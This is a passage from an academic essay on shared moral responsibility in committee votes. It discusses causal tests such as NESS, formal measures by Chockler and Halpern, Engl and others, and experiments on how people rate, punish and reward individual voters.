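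The other four committee members can vote in sixteen ways. If all of these are feasible, a vote for A has an avoidance potential of 16, because it never helps to cause U. A vote for U has a potential of 5, because it is not a cause in the five cases where at most one other member votes for U. If the only feasible result is that the other four all vote for U, the potentials are 1 for A and 0 for U. A U voter is therefore responsible in both cases, even if she is sure that U will win by a landslide.

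Braham and van Hees illustrate this with two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same time. Sniper 2 would have fired whatever sniper 1 did, so sniper 1 could not have saved the victim. But he could have avoided being a cause of the death, and they hold him responsible because he did not. By the same reasoning, each fisherman is responsible unless restraint was too much to ask because his family would have starved.

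The conditions leave open which alternatives are reasonable, and deciding that takes a moral judgement. We may be able to ask a person to give up driving a large car for pleasure, but not to give up using it to take a woman in labour to hospital, even if the emissions are the same. The conditions also do not determine how responsible anyone is.

The causal condition has its own problem, which Beckers (2019) illustrates in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* with a variation on an example by Harry Frankfurt. Jones injects a patient with a drug that causes a fatal allergic reaction. Unknown to Jones, Smith is behind a curtain and would have shot the patient if Jones had not injected him. The patient dies whatever Jones does, so in Braham and van Hees's version of the NESS test, nothing Jones does is necessary for any set of conditions to be sufficient for the death.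 The test therefore implies that Jones is not a cause of the death and cannot be responsible for it, even though he killed the patient.

Likewise, none of the five votes is a cause of the harm if the committee's chair would have imposed U had the members rejected it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which Jones votes for Smith and the army would have installed Smith anyway. If the army was certain to succeed, they give Jones a blameworthiness of 0, though they add that nobody could reasonably be certain of that.

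Beckers solves the problem by applying the NESS test to each step on the way to the harm. The injection causes the reaction, which causes the death. On the committee, the votes cause U to pass, which causes the harm. What the chair would have done is not part of that sequence. With this correction, all five members are causes. If they knew nothing of the chair's plan, they also believed that voting for A would make them less likely to be causes, which satisfies Beckers's version of the third condition. This is the most convincing answer to the no-difference defence, because it makes members responsible for what they knowingly helped bring about and still excuses those who had no reasonable alternative.

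### Members who abstain

Now suppose that four members vote for U and the fifth abstains. Whether she contributed depends on the voting rule. If U needs three votes, abstaining has the same effect as voting for A. If the proposal with more votes wins and ties go to U, abstaining can let U pass when a vote for A would have stopped it.

| | U needs three votes | Most votes win, ties go to U |
|---|---|---|
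| Parfit | not wrong as part of a harmful set | may be wrong as part of one |
| Goldman | not a partial cause | partial cause by omission |
| Kutz | accountable only if she meant to help U | accountable only if she meant to help U |
| Braham and van Hees | not responsible | responsible if voting for A was reasonable |

Under the second rule, two U votes and her abstention are enough to pass U, because the remaining two members can at most force a tie. Without her abstention, two U votes would not be enough, because the other three members could all vote for A. Her abstention therefore passes the NESS test, even though U would still have won by 4 to 1 if she had voted for A. She also belongs to one of Parfit's smallest groups, because she and two of the U voters could have defeated U by voting for A. Goldman accepts that omissions can be partial causes, but treats abstaining as a smaller contribution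 than voting for the harm.

Members abstain for different reasons. Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, separates bringing about an outcome from letting it happen, and asks in each case whether the person acted knowingly and whether she acted intentionally. A member who abstains because she cannot understand the safety study may let U pass without knowing that it is harmful. Another may know what U will do and abstain because she wants it to pass without having voted for it. Kutz's account applies to the second member even when U needs three votes and her abstention has no effect. This is reasonable as a judgement of her character, but it would be odd to hold her responsible for part of the damage.

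A member can also help U simply by attending. Suppose the committee can decide only if all five members are present. Each member's attendance, even that of someone who votes for A, then passes the but-for test. Braham and van Hees make a similar point in their draft about a member who votes against a decision but without whom the vote might never have taken place. Under this rule, a member who trusts the poll can stop U by staying away instead of casting a losing vote for A. Whether we can blame her for attending depends on what else her absence would block and how serious the harm is.

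## How people assign responsibility to voters in experiments

Arguments about shared responsibility often appeal to what most people would say about a case. Psychologists and economists have tested these claims by asking people how responsible individual voters are, and by letting them use money to punish or reward voters.

### Ratings of individual voters

Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, in *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, described committees of three or five politicians to 208 Americans recruited online. Each scenario gave the members' parties, which party supported the policy, how many votes the policy needed and how everyone voted. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 scenarios and rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible one or two members on the winning side were for the result.

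The ratings rose with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, so a voter got a higher rating the closer her vote came to being decisive. Ratings also tended to be higher if she voted against her party or if few colleagues voted as she did. In the model that fitted the ratings best, raising the degree from 1/5 to 1 added about 12 points, and being the only member to vote a certain way, instead of one of five, added about 22.

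The second effect might occur because a lone vote is surprising, or because a lone voter shares the result with nobody. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, tried to separate these explanations. They first asked 40 people how surprising and how important particular votes were. People rated a decisive vote 22 points more important when the policy needed only that vote than when it needed all five, although Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases.

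In their second experiment, participants rated voters' responsibility. The experiment has the same 170 scenarios as the earlier study and the same number of participants, with the same average age and sex ratio, so it is probably a new analysis of the same ratings and we should not count it as a replication. The analysis predicts a voter's rating from Chockler and Halpern's degree, the number of people who voted for the result, and how surprising her vote was. The next table applies its estimates to a U voter on the committee, but leaves out surprise, which would add most to the rating of a lone U voter.

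| Vote | Predicted rating | Chockler and Halpern | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, U needs one vote | 68 | 1 | 1 |
| 3–2, U needs three votes | 56 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4–1, U needs three votes | 44 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5–0, U needs three votes | 36 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 5–0, U needs five votes | 45 | 1 | 1/5 |

Neither measure fits the ratings well. Chockler and Halpern's degree is the same for a member who passes U alone and a member of a unanimous committee whose votes were all needed, but the predicted ratings differ by 23 points. Equal shares are the same in the last two rows, where the ratings differ by 9 points. People seem to care about both how close a vote was to being decisive and how many others voted the same way.

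Participants also held voters more responsible for unexpected votes. Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that such votes reveal more about the voter's own preferences, since a politician who votes with her party may only be following it. Vallentyne's measure also assigns more responsibility for unexpected votes. It gives a decisive vote for U 0.9 if the voter was 10% likely to cast it and 0.1 if she was 90% likely to. In the fitted model, the same difference in expectations adds about 17 points, so people seem to agree with Vallentyne that surprise increases responsibility, but not on how much.

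Later experiments in the same paper used moral questions. In one, 236 people judged votes on changing the font of government documents or on bringing back corporal punishment in schools. Across these experiments, the importance of a vote had more influence on judgments of responsibility, and how surprising it was had more influence on judgments of how wrong it was. This roughly fits the view that causing a harm is only one ground for blame.

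### Diffusion of responsibility as a feeling

The best-known evidence that people feel less responsible in groups, the psychological kind of diffusion, comes from an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were.

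The person in trouble may be no worse off with five listeners than with one. If each of the five independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would be 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. Langenhoff and colleagues cite a recent study of real public conflicts in which at least one bystander did something to help the victim in most cases.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility cannot explain why people in the experiment felt less responsible in a group. If nobody helps, any bystander could have changed the outcome alone, so each has a degree of 1 however many there are. Dividing responsibility equally does give each bystander a smaller share as the group grows, but it would be odd to treat this as support for equal division, because many would say that people are wrong to feel less responsible in a group.

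Experiments with teams complicate the picture further. Suppose two team members both fail at their tasks. If one success would have been enough for the team, each of them could have changed the result alone. If the team needed both to succeed, neither could. Participants nevertheless held a member more responsible in the case where the team needed both. Gerstenberg and colleagues explain this by how critical a person was beforehand:

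$$1-\frac{P(\text{team succeeds if she fails})}{P(\text{team succeeds if she succeeds})}$$

If each member has an even chance of success, this measure is 1 when the team needs both to succeed and 1/2 when it needs only one. It measures power before the event, so people may be using something like forward responsibility when they judge what has already happened. In the voting study, however, its effect was small and appeared only after the analysis accounted for how unusual each vote was. Halpern mentions further evidence that people consider how many different changes would have made someone decisive, as well as the smallest number of changes needed.

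### Engl's measure

Engl developed a measure for economic models that combines what an agent did with what she could expect when she acted. Let $d$ be the smallest number of other people who would have to change their strategies to make her decisive. Her causal responsibility is

$$\gamma\,E_0\!\left[\frac{1}{1+d}\right]+(1-\gamma)\,E_1\!\left[\frac{1}{1+d}\right]$$

$E_0$ averages over everything that was uncertain when she first acted, and $E_1$ averages over what is still uncertain at the end, such as how someone who never got a turn would have acted. A case counts as 0 if no such changes could have made her decisive for the outcome. The weight $\gamma$ depends on the person judging her.

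If two people fire guns, one with a 90% chance of killing a bystander and the other with a 10% chance, and each kills someone, the first part of the measure is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, and the second part is 1 for both. The first part would still be positive if both had missed, so the measure can assign responsibility for a death that did not occur.

After a 4 to 1 vote for U, the second part is 1/2 for each U voter, as in Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. If a U voter's colleagues were each equally likely to vote either way, the first part is 0.52 for that voter, the same as Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame.

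Engl tested the measure on 99 people in Cologne. They read about two people, A and B, whose choices led to some result, and said whether A was "not at all", "little", "medium" or "very" responsible for it. Each situation had two versions, and the measure gives A a higher degree of responsibility in the first.

| First version | Second version | "Very", first version | "Very", second version |
|---|---|---|---|
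| The result needed both A's and B's choices | Either choice was enough | 58% | 35% |
| B was 90% likely to make the matching choice that the result needed | B was 10% likely to make it | 88% | 27% |
| A let B decide, and B chose a result that A could have ruled out | A let B decide, and B chose a result that A could not have prevented | 26% | 5% |
| A brought the result about at once, and B would probably have prevented it | B would probably have brought it about anyway | 87% | 41% |

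All four differences were statistically significant. The measure is worse at predicting how much responsibility people assign. A's score is 0 in the second version of the third situation, but 74% of participants held A at least a little responsible. Engl paid people for giving the most common answer in their session, so the results partly show what they thought others would say. The results also fit other measures. In the second situation, for example, A raised the chance of the result from 10% to 90% in one version and lowered it from 90% to 10% in the other, so any measure based on raising probabilities would make the same prediction.

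### Punishing and rewarding voters

Ratings have no financial consequences, so economists have also studied what people do when they can take money from voters. In *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014) had three people vote in turn on whether to divide money equally or unequally between themselves and others who had no vote. Those without a vote could then punish individual voters, and they punished the pivotal voter significantly more than the other two.

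"Pivotal" here refers only to the voter whose vote completes the majority, which is a narrower meaning than in a secret ballot. If two of the three voters vote for the unequal division, both pass the but-for test, but only the later of the two is pivotal in this sense.

*Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to five voters and added rewards. Its 180 participants, mostly students in Konstanz, were either voters or recipients. In one version, the voters chose between two ways of dividing points in their group of ten. Either everyone got 5 points each, or the voters got 9 each and the recipients 1 each. Depending on the condition, recipients could give up a point of their own to punish voters, to reward them, or to do both. Each recipient decided what to do for every possible sequence of votes.

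The next table gives the average points for each vote on the winning side, alongside the scores the voter would get on three formal measures when the result is harmful.

| Vote for the winning side | Punishment for unfair result | Reward for fair result | NESS test | Risk | Strict causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.18 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1.52 | 1.19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
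| Fourth or fifth | lower | lower | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each measure fits part of the pattern. Recipients treated people who could still affect the result more severely than those who voted after it was certain, which fits the risk measure. They were also more severe toward the person whose vote made the result certain, which fits strict causation. The differences between the first and second people to vote for the winning side were not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that recipients were more severe toward someone for starting a majority.

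But how a person voted mattered most. In an analysis that included all the factors, choosing the unfair division added 0.78 points of punishment, and being pivotal for it added another 0.57. None of the three measures fully explains the 0.78 points, because recipients also punished two groups of people. The NESS test can't account for the punishment of people who voted for the unfair division when it lost, and the risk measure can't account for the punishment of people who voted for it after it had already won.

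The size of the majority had no significant effect on how much each voter was punished in this analysis. Recipients who could only punish did not behave as if they were dividing a fixed amount of responsibility among those who voted for the unfair result. The ratings, by contrast, fell as more people joined the winning side.

Bhatia and colleagues also tested a simple version of Engl's measure and an older one by Bartling and Fischbacher. The older measure resembles Vallentyne's, except that the shares add up to 1. Neither predicted a person's punishment better than the person's vote alone did. Engl reports better results for his measure in other experiments, where it still predicted punishment after he controlled for several other motives.

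The full set of factors explained only about a fifth of the variation in punishment, partly because recipients did not all follow the same rule. About 30% of the recipients who could punish but not reward rarely or never punished. The largest group punished voters who could still affect the result, especially the pivotal voter, and the rest punished unfair choices. Rewards followed the same three patterns. With about 30 recipients in each condition, the sizes of these groups are uncertain.

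The recipients who looked only at choices judged voters in a way similar to the results the risk measure gives for a secret majority vote. Heitzig and Hiller contrast the measure's all-or-nothing results with the idea that a group's responsibility should grow smoothly with the number of members who voted for the harm.

The effect of being pivotal is also in some doubt. It disappeared when recipients could both punish and reward. *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, a 2023 thesis from Hamburg, failed to replicate Bartling and colleagues' result and found that punishment depended on how unkind a voter's choice was. The evidence that people punish harmful choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they single out the vote that made the harm certain.

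### Blaming the person who made the proposal

Recipients may judge differently when they know less about the vote. Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson examined this in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*. Their main experiment had 96 participants. Five people with unequal numbers of votes divided money between themselves and a larger group of recipients. One of the five proposed a division, which needed 51 of the 100 votes to pass. Each recipient then had 30 points to deduct from the five, at no cost.

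When the division was unfair, recipients ignored how many votes each member had in about 80% of cases and concentrated on the proposer. A proposer with only 2 votes received about a fifth of the punishment, even when another member had 53 votes and could have decided the outcome alone. The member with the most votes was the other main target, but having a veto did not increase a member's punishment.

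These recipients did not learn how individual members had voted. Unless another member had a majority of the votes, the proposer was the only person they could be sure had favoured the unfair division, so recipients who wanted to punish harmful choices had an obvious reason to punish the proposer. This may help explain why proposing mattered so much here, while being the first to vote for the result made no significant difference when recipients could see every vote. Proposing also differs from voting because it determines what the others can vote for.

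In a follow-up with 24 people, recipients deducted about 15 points from someone who proposed an unfair division. They deducted just as much when the others voted the proposal down and everyone received an equal amount, so the deductions in that case look like punishment for an attempt.

The researchers also asked 1,004 people in Britain to guess how a committee had divided £30 between two charities. The guesses were closer to what the proposer wanted than to what other members wanted. This suggests that people punish proposers partly because they think proposers have more influence.

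### How shared responsibility changes behaviour

Voters seem to expect extra punishment for casting the pivotal vote. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, 63 of the 90 voters preferred the unfair division when they decided alone. When these voters voted third or fourth and could secure the unfair division, they voted for it only 51% and 59% of the time, respectively. They could instead vote for the fair division and hope that a later voter would complete the unfair majority. When they voted fifth with the vote tied, no later voter remained, and 65% of their votes were for the unfair division.

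A rule that punishes only the pivotal voter gives people a reason to pass the decision on, and it lets the early voters who made the unfair result possible escape punishment. A rule that holds every U voter responsible gives people less to gain from passing the decision on.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) studied groups in which one person's choice was enough to cause the whole harm. Each of eight people could take a larger payment, and if at least one did, eight mice died. In a second experiment, a charity lost money instead. If two or more people take the money, none of them passes the but-for test, because the harm would have happened without any one of them. People were more willing to take the money in these groups than when each decided alone about one mouse or a smaller donation.

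Participants also said how many of the other seven they expected to take the money. Engl finds that those who expected more of the others to take it were more likely to take it themselves, with a correlation of about 0.65 in both experiments. His measure predicts this, because each person's degree of responsibility falls as more people make the harmful choice. He argues that people care about how far they are from being decisive, because expecting more than one other person to take the money would make no difference to someone who cared only about being decisive.

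That argument would work if people were certain of their expectations. But if someone expects one of the other seven to take the money and thinks that each decides independently, there is a 34% chance that none of them will. If she expects two, the chance is 9%, and if she expects three, it is 2%. Her willingness to take the money could therefore rise gradually with the number she expects, even if she cared only about being decisive. The correlation may also arise because people who have decided to take the money assume that others will do the same. The comparison between groups and individuals is better evidence that sharing a decision makes people more willing to cause harm.

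El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig (2019) argue that people join collective decisions partly to protect themselves from regret, stress and punishment if things go wrong. This motive is not necessarily bad. A doctor who shares a difficult decision with colleagues may cope better with a patient's death, and the decision may be better too. But sharing a decision is dangerous when it makes it easier for people to do something that each would have refused to do alone, as in the mouse experiment.

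### What the experiments can tell us about the measures

When people's judgments differ from a formal measure, the people may be mistaken. According to a psychological theory that Langenhoff and colleagues describe, strong negative emotions create a desire to blame, which can lead observers to exaggerate the causal role of someone whose character they dislike. A measure that ignored character would then differ from ordinary judgment for a good reason. Similarly, people feel less responsible when others could help, but this does not show that they have less reason to help.

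It is also unclear what participants mean by "responsible". Someone who gives a voter 60 points may be judging what her vote caused, how much she deserves blame, or both. Punishment is even harder to interpret, because people may punish a voter to express anger, reduce inequality or discourage similar behaviour, without judging how much she contributed.

The evidence matters more when a measure's main support is that it matches common judgment. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility reflects one thing that people care about, but it treats a lone decision-maker and one of several necessary voters alike, while people distinguish between them. This is an objection to using the degree alone to predict whom shareholders will blame for a board's decision, but not to using it to find weak points in a computer system.

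People's judgments of responsibility also matter to anyone who wants others to apply a measure of it. Suppose a company divides a fixed penalty equally among the directors who voted for a harmful proposal. After a 5 to 0 vote, each would pay three-fifths of what she would have paid after a 3 to 2 vote. Shareholders who judge each director by her own vote would probably think this too lenient, and might try to remove the directors as well. The company could have good reasons for the rule, such as keeping the total penalty from exceeding the damage, but it would have to explain them.
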